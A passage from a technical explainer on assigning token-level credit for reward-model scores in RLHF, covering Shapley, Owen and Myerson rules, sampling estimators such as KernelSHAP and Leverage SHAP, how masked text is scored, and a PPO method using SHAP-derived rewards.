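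The weakness of Myerson's rule is its assumption that separated words don't affect each other. In the example, "I" and "apples" together score 0.2 less than the sum of their separate scores. Myerson's rule counts this loss only when "like" is also present, and then divides it equally among all three tokens, even though "like" didn't contribute to it. In general, the rule divides any bonus or penalty from the interaction of two distant words equally among those two words and all the words between them. Suppose a reply gives sound advice and then contradicts it a hundred words later. If the reward model lowers the score heavily for the contradiction, the hundred words in between would receive most of the penalty, and the advice and the sentence contradicting it only a small part. The assumption is much safer for a short phrase, where the interacting words are usually close together.

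### Where to cut a response

All of these rules leave open what counts as a player or a group. Take a response of 200 tokens, and assume that a phrase averages four tokens and a sentence 20. The numbers of reward calls then look like this:

| Unit | Players | All coalitions | Balanced partition tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | about 10^60 | about 29,000 |
| Phrases from a parser | 50 | about 10^15 | about 1,800 |
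| Blocks of 16 tokens | 13 | 8,192 | 124 |
| Sentences | 10 | 1,024 | 76 |

Token-level attribution is the most fine-grained, but tokens aren't always meaningful units. A tokenizer may split "heartwarming" into two or three pieces, and no reader could say what each piece contributes. Cao and colleagues recommend tokens only for very short responses, such as their film reviews of 16 to 24 tokens.

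For medium-length responses, they use a constituency parser, a program that divides a sentence into nested grammatical units such as noun phrases and verb phrases. This suits the wine stain reply, where a cut between the two instructions separates the good advice from the bad. The method can't distinguish between words inside a phrase, so if "cold" were the only good word in "with cold water", the other two would share its credit. The parser may also do badly on program code, formulas or broken sentences. And because grammatical units are nested, someone has to decide which level to cut at.

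Sentences are easier to find, and most still make sense when others are missing. Cao and colleagues use them for longer responses. But sentence-level credit helps only when good and bad content fall in different sentences. The wine stain reply is a single sentence, so splitting it by sentence would leave its score undivided.

Blocks of a fixed length need no parser and work on any text, including code. They also make the number of reward calls predictable. But their boundaries don't follow the meaning of the text. Blocks of four words would divide the reply into "Blot it with cold", "water, then iron it" and "dry". The middle block contains the end of the good advice and the start of the bad, so its credit doesn't reflect either one alone, and removing it leaves "Blot it with cold dry".

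Splitting a response into more spans also moves credit between its parts. In the earlier example, the premise and conclusion score only together and get 0.5 each. If the policy writes the second sentence as two shorter ones, and all three are needed for the score, each gets a third. The first sentence loses a third of its credit, although its words and the total score have not changed. Efficiency prevents the policy from raising its total reward this way, but the change in punctuation still shifts reinforcement from the first sentence to the others.

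If the two shorter sentences form one group, Owen's value restores the first sentence's 0.5 and gives the other two 0.25 each. Dividing a group more finely never changes what the other groups receive. In the earlier example, repeating B cut A's share from 0.7 to 0.6. Putting both copies of B in one group returns A's share to 0.7 and gives each copy 0.35. This depends on the right grouping, though, and a parser that groups neighboring words won't group a sentence on the first line with its paraphrase on the tenth.

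## Estimating Shapley values: permutation sampling, KernelSHAP and later methods

Owen's and Myerson's rules require fewer reward model calls because they change how the score is divided. One can instead keep Shapley's rule and estimate each share from a sample of coalitions, which introduces some random error.

### Permutation sampling

Since the Shapley value is an average over orders, a random sample of orders gives an estimate of it. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, proposed this for cooperative games in general. Saavedra-Nieves (2022), in *Sampling techniques for the approximation of solutions for TU games*, sets out the steps:

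1. Draw ℓ orders of the players at random. Every order has the same chance each time, and repeats are allowed.
2. In each order, add the players one at a time and record how much each of them changes the score.
3. Average the recorded changes for each player.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. All orders are equally likely, so the expected change from adding a player is that player's Shapley value.

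Efficiency holds in every order. The first player gets v(first) − v(empty), the second gets v(first two) − v(first), and so on, so the shares sum to v(all) − v(empty). The shares from a single order therefore have the right total, though individual shares may be far from the Shapley values. A player that never changes the score also gets exactly zero in every order. Symmetry holds only on average, because two interchangeable players can get different shares depending on their positions in the order.

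For 50 tokens, one order passes through 51 coalitions, from the empty response to the full one. All orders share the empty and full responses, so each order needs 49 new reward calls, and 100 orders take 4,902 calls in total.

If a player's marginal contribution has a standard deviation of θ across orders, the estimate from ℓ sampled orders has a standard error of θ/√ℓ, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. For "like" in "I like apples", θ is 0.134, so 100 orders would give a standard error of 0.013.

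Usually nobody knows θ in advance. Saavedra-Nieves gives a sample size that needs only the range w, the gap between the player's smallest and largest possible marginal contribution. To keep the error within ε with probability 1 − α, it is enough to take

ℓ ≥ ln(2/α) · w² / (2ε²)

With a range of 1, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to 185 orders, or about 9,000 calls for 50 tokens. An error of at most 0.02 would take about 226,000 calls. The bound is pessimistic because it allows for the worst pattern of contributions within the range. But the smaller error may well be the relevant one, because if a response scores 2.0 more than the empty one, its 50 tokens have an average share of only 0.04. If θ is 0.2 for a typical token, the standard error after 100 orders is 0.02, half the average share.

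The same procedure estimates the Owen value if one draws only the orders that the grouping allows. Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues refine the procedure in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*. They sort a player's marginal contributions by the player's place in the order and sample more from the places where the contributions vary most, and they report average gains of around 30%.

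### KernelSHAP

Permutation sampling uses each score at most twice per order, once for the token that has just joined and once for the next. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced KernelSHAP, which uses every score to estimate every share. It approximates the reward model with an additive surrogate, a formula in which each token adds a fixed amount whenever it is present:

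g(z) = φ_0 + φ_1 z_1 + … + φ_M z_M

Here z_i is 1 if token i is in the coalition and 0 if not, and M is the number of tokens. The method chooses the φ's to minimize the squared gaps between the surrogate and the reward model's scores, weighting a coalition of s tokens by the Shapley kernel:

k(s) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weight is infinite. The surrogate must therefore match those two scores exactly, which means that φ_0 = v(empty) and the other φ's add up to v(all) − v(empty), as efficiency requires. Lundberg and Lee proved that the φ's that minimize the weighted gaps over all coalitions are the Shapley values, and they acknowledge an equivalent 1988 result in econometrics.

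In the three-token example, φ_0 is 0 and the shares a, b and c of "I", "like" and "apples" must add up to 2.1. All six interior coalitions have the same weight, 2/(3 · 1 · 2) = 1/3, so the task is to minimize

(a − 0.3)² + (b − 0.5)² + (c − 1.2)² + (a + b − 0.9)² + (a + c − 1.3)² + (b + c − 1.7)²

Since a + b = 2.1 − c, the fourth term equals (c − 1.2)². In the same way, the fifth equals (b − 0.8)² and the sixth (a − 0.4)². Each share now appears in two terms:

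(a − 0.3)² + (a − 0.4)² + (b − 0.5)² + (b − 0.8)² + (c − 1.2)² + (c − 1.2)²

Taken separately, the best values are the midpoints 0.35, 0.65 and 1.20. They add up to 2.2, which is 0.1 too much. Moving any of the three by the same amount increases the error equally, so the best correction subtracts a third of 0.1 from each. This gives the Shapley values, 0.317, 0.617 and 1.167.

This works even if the surrogate fits the scores poorly. Here, the surrogate predicts 1.48 for "I apples", but the reward model's score is 1.3.

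Koo and colleagues describe this regression with a different weight, s!(M − s − 1)!/M!, which belongs in the formula that averages marginal contributions. For three tokens, this weight is 1/6 for single tokens and 1/3 for pairs, and the regression would return 0.311, 0.644 and 1.144 even with both constraints in place. The error did not affect their reported shares, which they calculated from marginal contributions.

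With more tokens, one can score only a sample of the coalitions. The standard version draws coalitions with probability proportional to the kernel, then fits an ordinary regression under the two constraints. The kernel favors very small and very large coalitions, so for a 50-token response, about 23% of the draws contain either a single token or all but one.

Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with an older sampling method on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its inputs and one that used only 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times and found KernelSHAP more accurate for the same number of model evaluations. The comparison was somewhat favorable to KernelSHAP because the older method sampled separately for each input, whereas Castro and colleagues' procedure gets a contribution for every input from each order. KernelSHAP also ran with a penalty that favors shares of zero,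 which suits the second tree because it doesn't use 97 of its inputs.

### Paired sampling and error estimates

A small sample can make the regression's estimates badly wrong. Suppose a response consists of a premise, a conclusion and a stray comma, and scores 1.0 if the premise and conclusion are both present and 0 otherwise. If the sample contains only "premise alone" and "conclusion alone", both with a score of 0, the best fit assigns 0 to each of them and the full 1.0 to the comma, because the shares must add up to 1.0.

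In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) proposed sampling each coalition together with its complement, which contains all the other tokens. In the example, this adds "conclusion and comma" and "premise and comma", which also score 0. Removing the premise from the full response therefore lowers the score by 1.0, while adding it to the empty response doesn't change the score, and the regression assigns the premise the average, 0.5. The conclusion gets 0.5 for the same reason, and the comma gets 0.

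Pairing each coalition with its complement removes all the error from interactions between two tokens, leaving only the error from interactions among three or more. For a coalition S, the paired estimate is the average of what S adds to the empty response and what the full response loses without S. A bonus between two tokens in S counts in both figures, so all of it enters the average. A bonus between a token in S and one outside counts only in the loss, so half of it enters the average, and half is what Shapley's rule gives to the token in S. If tokens interacted only in pairs, 49 suitable pairs of coalitions would determine the Shapley values of 50 tokens exactly, using 100 reward calls including those for the empty and full responses. One random order and its reverse would do the same with the same number of calls.

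In Covert and Lee's experiments on four tabular datasets, including census and bank marketing data, KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 13.7 times as many samples (9 times on average) to reach the same accuracy without pairing as with it.

They also examined whether KernelSHAP is unbiased, which is hard to prove because the random sample enters both sides of the regression equations. They derived a provably unbiased version, but it did much worse. Without pairing, it needed from 90 to more than 17,000 times as many samples as the paired original. With an additive score, for example, the original regression recovers the exact shares once it has enough different coalitions, because the same sample is used on both sides and the sampling errors cancel. The unbiased version calculates one side exactly and samples the other, so the errors don't cancel. Almost all of the original's measured error came from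 variance rather than bias.

Covert and Lee also show how to decide when to stop sampling. The variance of the unbiased estimate falls in proportion to 1/n for n samples, and the variance of the original estimate appears to do the same. A program can therefore compute several estimates from small subsamples, measure how much they differ, and scale the result to the full sample. They suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation is below a fraction t of the gap between the largest and smallest share, with t = 0.01 as an example. The number of samples required grows as 1/t², so t = 0.1 requires a hundredth as many samples as t = 0.01.

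### Which coalitions to sample

Drawing coalitions in proportion to the kernel was a heuristic. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replace it with a rule from regression theory. The leverage score of an observation measures how much the fit depends on it, and sampling by leverage gives a nearly optimal fit from few observations. Computing these scores normally requires going through every coalition, but Musco and Witter proved that a coalition of s out of n players has a leverage of 1/C(n, s), so all sizes have the same total leverage. Their method, Leverage SHAP, picks a size at random from 1 to n − 1, picks a random coalition of that size together with its complement, and adjusts the regression weights to correct for the changed probabilities. With 50 tokens, only about 4% of the draws contain one token or all but one.

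The estimate still satisfies efficiency. With a number of evaluations that grows slightly faster than n, the squared error in the shares is guaranteed, with high probability, to be at most ε · γ times the sum of the squared Shapley values. The factor γ measures how poorly the best additive surrogate fits the coalition values. It is about 0.08 for "I like apples" and would be larger for a response whose parts depend strongly on each other. The guarantee is therefore weaker for such responses, which are also the hardest to assign credit in. Musco and Witter add that later work has established a guarantee for the original KernelSHAP too.

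They tested the method on eight datasets with tree-based models, for which a special algorithm computes exact Shapley values. The optimized version of KernelSHAP in the table is the one in the SHAP software package, which already uses pairing. The figures are median squared errors relative to the squared size of the true values, at 10 evaluations per input:

| Dataset | KernelSHAP | Optimized KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
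|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 0.0412 | 0.0049 | 0.0010 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 0.0380 | 0.0041 | 0.0023 |
| Communities (crime rates) | 0.0876 | 0.0161 | 0.0092 |

After square roots are taken, the error on the Communities data falls from about 30% of the true values to 13% and then 10%. Most of this reduction comes from pairing. When Musco and Witter switched off components of their method one at a time, pairing alone cut the squared error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size.

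For a 50-token response, 10 evaluations per token would be 500 reward calls, a tenth of the 5,000 needed for 100 orders. But 500 calls would probably not be as accurate on text. The trees in these tests were at most four levels deep, so no interaction involved more than four inputs, while a reward model's score can depend on interactions among many more tokens.

When there are few players, repeated draws also waste calls. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) changes KernelSHAP so that it never draws the same coalition twice. Musco and Witter found that sampling without replacement helps most when the sample size approaches the total number of coalitions, and makes little difference for large n. It could help when the players are ten sentences, which have only 1,024 coalitions.

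### Comparisons at equal cost

Researchers disagree about whether regression or permutation sampling is better, largely because they measure computation differently. *Shapley Values* (2025), a mathematical study of the paired versions of both, gives an example with 10 players. Permutation sampling is clearly more precise per sample, but each sample is an ordering of the players and its reverse, which takes 20 evaluations, while a KernelSHAP sample takes two. The paper concludes that KernelSHAP is preferable if evaluations account for most of the computation. Musco and Witter also found Leverage SHAP consistently more accurate than permutation sampling.

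*Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) reports the reverse ranking. Its players are training examples, and their values measure how much each one helps a simple predictor. The experiments gave every method the same computing time as an exact algorithm. With 150 examples, permutation sampling had a median rank correlation of 0.93 with the exact values, and KernelSHAP did much worse. In a test of detecting examples with altered targets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the exact values scored 0.963, permutation sampling 0.962 and KernelSHAP 0.655. Owen sampling, which estimates ordinary Shapley values rather than Owen values, did best overall.

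The paper attributes KernelSHAP's weakness to a shortcut specific to this problem. Processing one set of examples gives Owen sampling the marginal contribution of every example, but gives KernelSHAP only one value. Reward models offer no such shortcut because each coalition needs its own call. The comparisons per evaluation are therefore more relevant to dividing a reward, and they favor paired regression. These comparisons used tabular data or small constructed games, so the size of the advantage for reward models that score text is still unknown.

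### Looking for interactions directly

KernelSHAP's surrogate has no terms for interactions, so every interaction of three or more tokens acts as noise in the regression. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds such terms, then splits each estimated interaction effect among its tokens by Shapley's rule. The difficulty is that fifty tokens have 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and the number of evaluations must grow at least in proportion to the number of terms. Paired sampling already handles pairs, so only terms for larger groups could justify the extra evaluations, and those terms are the most numerous.

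*SPEX* (2025) avoids listing all the groups by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It uses ideas from the theory of error-correcting codes, which can locate a few corrupted bits in a long message without checking every bit. SPEX removes words in designed patterns and infers from the scores which groups are responsible for the changes. It handles more than 1,000 inputs. An earlier framework for interactions was limited to about 20, according to *ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor to SPEX designed to need fewer model calls. On sentiment and question-answering texts, SPEX predicted the effect of removing words better than the methods it was compared with.

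That would be long enough for most responses. But the SPEX paper warns that the method can fail if the interactions are not sparse, and that it may need too many samples when each model call takes a lot of compute. An analyst explaining one important answer can run that many, but a training run has to divide the scores of thousands of responses.

### Trained explainers

All these methods start from scratch with each new response, but Musco and Witter note that information from one input can reduce the computation needed to find Shapley values for another. FastSHAP, which Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues published in 2022, uses such information by training a neural network to predict the shares. The network takes an input and outputs one number per player. Training adjusts it to reduce KernelSHAP's weighted squared error over many inputs and randomly drawn coalitions. Training requires only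 a few scored coalitions per input, since the network learns what similar inputs have in common. Once trained, it produces all the shares for an input in a single pass. To preserve efficiency, one can spread any difference between the predicted total and v(all) − v(empty) equally over the players.

A trained explainer would replace hundreds of reward model calls per response with one pass through the explainer. But the policy keeps changing, so an explainer trained on earlier responses may be wrong about current ones and would need fresh coalition scores throughout the run. Sampling errors differ every time, whereas a trained explainer makes the same mistake on similar responses. If it overrates a phrase, the policy gets undeserved reward each time it uses that phrase and will learn to use it more.

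### When a noisy estimate becomes a reward

Random errors are less harmful in training than in an explanation that somebody reads once. Write the estimated share of token t as φ_t + e_t. If the errors average to zero for any given response, then

E[ Σ_t (φ_t + e_t) · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ] = E[ Σ_t φ_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

and the average update is the same as with exact shares. The same holds if the weight is a return-to-go, which is a sum of shares. PPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move makes this only approximately true in practice, but the main effect of the errors is to make the updates noisier.

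Updates are noisy even when the shares are exact, because each response is only one sample of what the policy might write. This suggests using few orders per response. Suppose the exact share of some kind of phrase has a standard deviation of 0.2 across responses, and its marginal contribution has the same standard deviation across orders. The variance of the estimated share is then 0.04 + 0.04/4 = 0.05 with 4 orders per response, and 0.0404 with 100. Generating 24% more responses with 4 orders each would reduce the noise in the average as much as using 100 orders, with about a twentieth of the reward calls.

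Sampling error makes single updates less reliable. If a token has a true share of 0.04 and a standard error of 0.02, the estimate has the wrong sign about 2% of the time. With 10 orders instead of 100, the standard error is 0.063 and the sign is wrong about a quarter of the time. A share as large as the −0.8 for "iron it dry" would keep its sign either way. Efficiency also limits how much error accumulates, because the errors in a response must sum to zero. The return-to-go at the first token includes every share, so it has no estimation error. Halfway through the 50 tokens, its standard error is only about 0.07 if each token has a standard error of 0.02 and the errors are otherwise uncorrelated.

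These arguments fail if a training system transforms the shares before using them. Suppose a developer sets all negative shares to zero, and a token's true share is zero but its estimate has a standard error of 0.02. Only its positive errors remain, so it receives 0.008 on average. Fifty such tokens would receive 0.4 in total despite contributing nothing, and the policy could raise its reward by writing more of them. Koo and colleagues treat their SHAP scores as uncertain estimates for a related reason, since such explanation methods are known to be sensitive to noise.

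Coalition values can also be random, for example if a program replaces missing words with randomly chosen ones. Covert and Lee showed that a regression using a single random set of replacements for each sampled coalition still converges to the Shapley values of the average score, provided that the scores of the empty and full responses are averages. It is therefore unnecessary to average each coalition's score over many sets of replacements, which multiplies the number of reward calls. In their experiments on two similar problems, the version that averaged first was too slow to finish.

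## What the reward model sees when words are left out

Every estimator needs coalition values, which are the reward model's scores for texts built from subsets of the response's words. Shapley's formula doesn't specify how to build these texts. If a program leaves "with cold water" out of the reply "Blot it with cold water, then iron it dry", it can close the gap, leave it blank, or fill it with something else. These methods produce different scores and therefore different attributions, all of which satisfy Shapley's axioms.

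### Five ways to handle the missing words

| Method | What a word's share then measures | Cost per coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the words and join the rest | The effect of writing a shorter reply without the word | One reward call |
| Blank spaces | The effect of erasing the word and leaving a hole | One reward call |
| Mask token | The effect of hiding the word from the reward model | One reward call, plus training on masked text |
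| Fixed neutral text | How much better the word is than one particular replacement | One reward call |
| Resampling from the policy | How much the word raises the score that the policy can expect | One generated text and one reward call per sample |

Deletion works well here, because "Blot it, then iron it dry" is a reply the policy could have written. In other cases, deletion creates a new claim. Without "not", "do not iron it" becomes advice to iron, so the share of "not" includes the harm of the opposite advice. Deletion also shortens the response. Preference data may favor longer responses, as Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) note in *reWordBench*, and a reward model with this bias would give every word a little credit for adding length.

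Replacing omitted words with spaces keeps the other words in place and roughly preserves the length. But finished responses rarely contain long runs of spaces, so the score of such a text is hard to interpret.

A mask token is a symbol that stands for a missing word. Some older language models, such as BERT, were trained on text with masked words, but most current reward models start from models that generate text left to right and were not trained with mask tokens. A developer could train the reward model on randomly masked responses, with the complete response's score as the target. If the training minimizes squared error, the ideal output for a masked response is the average score of all complete responses that match the visible words.

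When neutral text replaces a span, the span's share depends on the replacement. If the program replaces "iron it dry" with "let it dry", the ironing advice gets a large negative share. If the replacement is "tumble-dry it hot", which can also set a stain, the share may be close to zero. The replacement also has to fit the grammar around it, so one stock phrase won't work everywhere.

Resampling keeps the words in S and lets the policy write the rest:

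v(S) = E[ r(x, Y) | Y contains the words of S in their original places ]

Here x is the prompt, Y is a response drawn from the policy, and r is the reward model's score. Cao and colleagues name this as the ideal and then use blanks as a practical approximation. One obstacle to the ideal is that sampling is slow. A reward model can process a 200-token response in one pass, whereas the policy needs 200 passes to write one. Covert and Lee's result on random replacements suggests that one sample per coalition could be enough, but the policy still has to generate that sample. The policy also only continues a text from its end, so filling a gap to fit the words that follow requires a model trained for the purpose or a huge number of attempts.

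### Broken grammar and missing content

A reward model trained on finished responses may give a low score because the text is broken, whether or not the missing words mattered. How much this distorts the Shapley values depends on the form of this penalty.

Suppose that leaving out any number of words lowers the score by 0.5, and that the empty response incurs this penalty too. Only the full response avoids it, and the n players share the credit equally, so each gets an extra 0.5/n. With 50 tokens, this is 0.01 each, whereas leave-one-out would give every token the whole 0.5. If the empty response counts as zero, as in the method of Cao and colleagues, the penalty cancels out completely, because the first player to join lowers the score by 0.5, the last raises it by the same amount, and every player is equally likely to be first or last.

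Penalties that depend on which words are missing do more harm. Suppose "Blot it cold water" scores 0.3 less than its content deserves because "with" is missing. If "cold water" is added before "with", it loses 0.3, and "with" then gains 0.3 by removing the penalty. If "with" is added first, there is no penalty. On average, "with" gains 0.15 and "cold water" loses 0.15. The shares still add up to the right total, so checking efficiency would not reveal that the policy is earning reward for a preposition.

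Treating whole phrases as players avoids many of these breaks. Nath and colleagues go further and join only neighboring segments, because skipping the middle of a text produces fragments that may confuse the scoring. They also argue that standard preference reward models can't score partial responses, which the method of Cao and colleagues requires. The problem is milder in Nath and colleagues' main application, product search, because a phrase like "blue midi dress" is already a valid query. Still, Cao and colleagues report faster training with blanks, so scores for broken text must contain some useful information.

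### How reward models score incomplete responses

Deleting a single word seems to matter little. Wu and colleagues deleted one random word from the prompt and one from each response, then tested whether ten leading reward models could still pick the better response in each pair. Accuracy fell by at most 4 percentage points. But they excluded deletions that changed the text too much according to an automatic similarity measure, and comparing two responses doesn't reveal a penalty that lowers both scores equally. Coalitions also leave out far more text than this test did, half the words on average if all sizes are equally likely. Fluent replacements aren't necessarily safer than deletions. When a language model paraphrased the prompts and responses, the accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter reward model fell from 91% to 75%.

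Larger cuts have larger effects. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models that estimate whether a math solution is correct. Removing the question generally changed the scores less than removing half of the solution's steps, and removing everything except the final answer changed them most. They also used the scores to choose the best of several solutions, with these average accuracies on four math benchmarks:

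| What the reward model scored | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| Full solution without the question | 65.3% | 66.1% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 64.4% | 65.5% |

Choosing among four solutions by their second halves gained nothing over the 64.4% accuracy without any selection. Part of this loss is to be expected, because the missing half may have contained the mistake.

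The same ambiguity affects tests on the beginnings of responses. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut pairs of dialogue responses to the same length. The beginning of the preferred response scored higher only 57% of the time at 5 tokens and 60% at 50, compared with 50% for guessing. However, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which stood in for human judges, did little or no better, since five tokens often don't show which response will turn out better.

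Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, provides a way to separate missing information from poor scoring. He trained ordinary reward models, and others with extra terms in the training loss that make the readings at earlier tokens predict the final score. He then measured how often each picked the preferred response, from its reading halfway through and from its reading at the end:

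| Base model | Ordinary, halfway | Retrained, halfway | Ordinary, end | Retrained, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |

The first halves of the responses therefore contained most of the information needed, but the ordinary models' scores did not reflect it. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) similarly reports that reward models trained on shortened responses sometimes beat those trained on full ones, and that accuracy fell slightly when 30% or less of the text remained.

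A score read halfway through a response isn't quite the same as a score for a shortened response. An ordinary reward model isn't trained to score middle positions, but a program can end a shortened text the same way as a finished one. This may explain why *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found better results with a reward model based on DeBERTa, which scores any text as a whole. The correlation between partial and final scores rose from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third. The test used only 50 prompts, and the correlation across prompts may be high partly because some prompts lead to low scores whatever the policy writes.

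Penalties for cut-off text also vary between graders. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) examined five general language models that graded a dental hygiene coach's answers, including 35 that were cut off. All five gave the cut-off answers lower marks for following instructions, but the drop ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. One gave them slightly higher marks for completeness, 0.81 against 0.78 for the rest.

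Each of these studies either cuts off part of a text, drops single words or removes whole steps. None tests isolated words such as "Blot … water … iron", although most token-level coalitions look like that. We lack evidence that reward models score such inputs sensibly.

### Conditional and interventional values

An older dispute about explaining predictions also concerns the choice of filler. Lundberg and Lee defined a coalition's value as the model's expected output given the known inputs, which is a conditional value. To make this easier to compute, they filled in the missing inputs as if these were independent of the known ones, which gives an interventional value. Resampling from the policy is conditional, because the new words have to fit the ones that remain. Blanks and fixed neutral text are simple interventional methods, in which the filler is the same whatever words remain.

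Sundararajan and Najmi object that conditional values give credit to inputs that the model ignores. Suppose a reward model gives 1.0 to any reply that mentions cold water and 0 to all others. The policy mentions cold water in 60% of its replies, but in 90% of those that start with "Blot". For a reply that contains both, the values are:

| | empty | "Blot" | "cold water" | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
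| Conditional | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Interventional | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The conditional shares are 0.15 for "Blot" and 0.25 for "cold water", and the interventional shares are 0 and 0.4. Both divisions satisfy the null player axiom. "Blot" is not a null player in the conditional game because it changes the coalition values there, even though the reward model's score doesn't depend on it.

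Janzing and colleagues defend interventional values on causal grounds. They argue that a model's inputs can be set to anything, so correlations between those inputs in the world have no bearing on how each one affects the output. Kumar and colleagues reply that this means relying on the model's output for inputs that would never occur, but they also criticize conditional values. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer an explicit baseline, which at least makes clear what the input is being compared with.

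These critics want to explain the scoring model, whereas training requires finding out which of the policy's choices raised the score. Starting with "Blot" raised the chance of a good reply from 60% to 90%, so that choice deserves credit even though the word itself doesn't affect the reward model's score. Conditional values are therefore better for training, if they are feasible to compute. But they give "Blot" too small a share, 0.15 instead of 0.3, because in half of the orders "cold water" is already there when "Blot" is added, and the policy never writes in that order.

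### Credit in writing order

If Frye and colleagues' asymmetric Shapley values use only the order in which the tokens were written, a token's share is the change in score when it is added to the tokens before it, v(first t tokens) − v(first t − 1 tokens). For "I like apples", the shares are 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2.

When Shapley's rule is restricted to the order in which the tokens were written, every coalition is a prefix, so there are no holes to fill and resampling only requires the policy to continue writing. The value of a prefix is then the policy's expected return from that point, which is the V(s) that PPO's critic estimates. A token's attribution is the difference between the values after and before it is added. Without discounting or KL penalties, this is exactly the token's advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. "Blot" gets its full 0.3 under this attribution.

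Expected scores also weaken the main objection to crediting tokens in the order they were written, which is that a conclusion gets all the credit and the premise it depends on gets none. This happens if the reward model scores the premise as a finished response and gives it no credit. Suppose instead that the expected final score is 0.5 before the policy writes the premise and 0.8 afterward, because the policy usually goes on to the right conclusion. If the final score is 1.0, the premise gets 0.3 and the conclusion gets 0.2.

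The approximation that needs the least compute takes the prefix scores from an ordinary reward model. *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback* uses this approximation in a method called RED, which needs only one pass over the response. In the paper's illustration, the response "Yes, Walter Elias Disney was indeed the original creator of Mickey Mouse" scores 0.80, and "Yes" gets 0.40 of it. Huang and colleagues consider this kind of prefix score invalid, and Nikulkov found such scores to be close to chance, so one might expect RED to fail.

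In the reported tests, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to answer questions reached an average reward of 3.48 with RED, against 1.46 with ordinary PPO and −0.43 with attention-based credit. GPT-4 preferred the RED model's answers to the starting model's 59.5% of the time, against 33.5% for the PPO model's. On Reddit summaries, RED's average reward was almost the same as PPO's (0.222 against 0.218), though GPT-4 preferred its summaries more often (65.5% against 56.5%). The RED policy for questions also drifted further from the starting model, which may account for part of its higher reward. For the newer LLaMA 3, the summarization table has the same reward scores as the question-answering table, probably because of a copying error.

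The arithmetic explains why poor readings need not ruin training. When one adds up the differences from token t to the end, everything cancels except two terms:

return-to-go at t = r(full response) − r(first t − 1 tokens)

The second term depends only on text that the policy has already written, so it is a baseline and can't change the average update, even when it is inaccurate. The readings reduce noise in the updates if they are good and add noise if they are bad. When PPO's λ is below 1, however, errors in the readings can bias the updates until the critic has learned to cancel them. Shares averaged over all orders can change the average update, because an early token's share can depend on words that come later.

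Nikulkov improves the readings themselves with a training loss that penalizes the squared gap between each reading and the final score. The ideal reading is therefore the expected final score given the text so far. The loss also penalizes gaps between neighboring readings, because most tokens add little. When a response listed the Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the reading dropped sharply at the error and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed. The readings are still imperfect forecasts, and they often jump sharply at the end marker. They are also based on continuations like those in the training data, but the policy changes during training.

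In a test of finding the first wrong step in math solutions, a version trained on math data without step labels scored 44.9 out of 100. Attention-based credit, applied to the same reward model, scored 24.7. The best model trained on step labels scored 78.3.

Nikulkov also used the retrained reward model, which scores prefixes better, as PPO's critic without training it further. This cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with similar reward scores. In another variant, a small add-on to the critic was still trained. A language model judge preferred that policy's answers about as often as those from ordinary PPO (33.7% and 34.3% of the time), and the remaining comparisons were tied or inconsistent.

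Adding words in writing order breaks symmetry. Words within a sentence often depend on each other in both directions, and whichever comes last gets the credit for completing the meaning, unless the forecast already reflected it. Frye and colleagues' method also allows fixing the order of only some players. For example, one could add sentences in writing order and average over all orders of the phrases within each sentence. Ten sentences of five phrases each would then need 311 coalition values instead of about 10^15, and any holes would appear only in the last sentence of each partial text.

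## April 2025: SHAP scores in PPO, weighted by Bayesian optimization

In April 2025, Koo and colleagues published a method that uses SHAP to divide the reward model's score among tokens and then trains a chatbot on the result with PPO. The method converts the tokens' Shapley values into fractions of the score instead of using them directly as rewards. It then mixes these fractions with the ordinary terminal reward, in proportions set by Bayesian optimization.

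### From token scores to rewards

Koo and colleagues tried SHAP and an older explanation method, LIME, as sources of token scores. LIME also fits an additive surrogate to the reward model's scores for partly masked responses. However, it gives the most weight to coalitions close to the full response and can add a penalty that keeps the surrogate simple. Its scores are therefore not Shapley values and may not satisfy efficiency.

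For each response, the method works like this:

1. The reward model gives the finished response a score, r.
2. SHAP or LIME collects scores for masked versions of the response and computes a number φ_t for each token.
3. A softmax converts these numbers into positive fractions that add up to one: p_t = e^(φ_t) / Σ_j e^(φ_j).
4. Each token receives w₁ · p_t · r. The last token also receives w₂ · r, and the two weights add up to one.
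5. PPO trains on these rewards, with the usual KL penalty.

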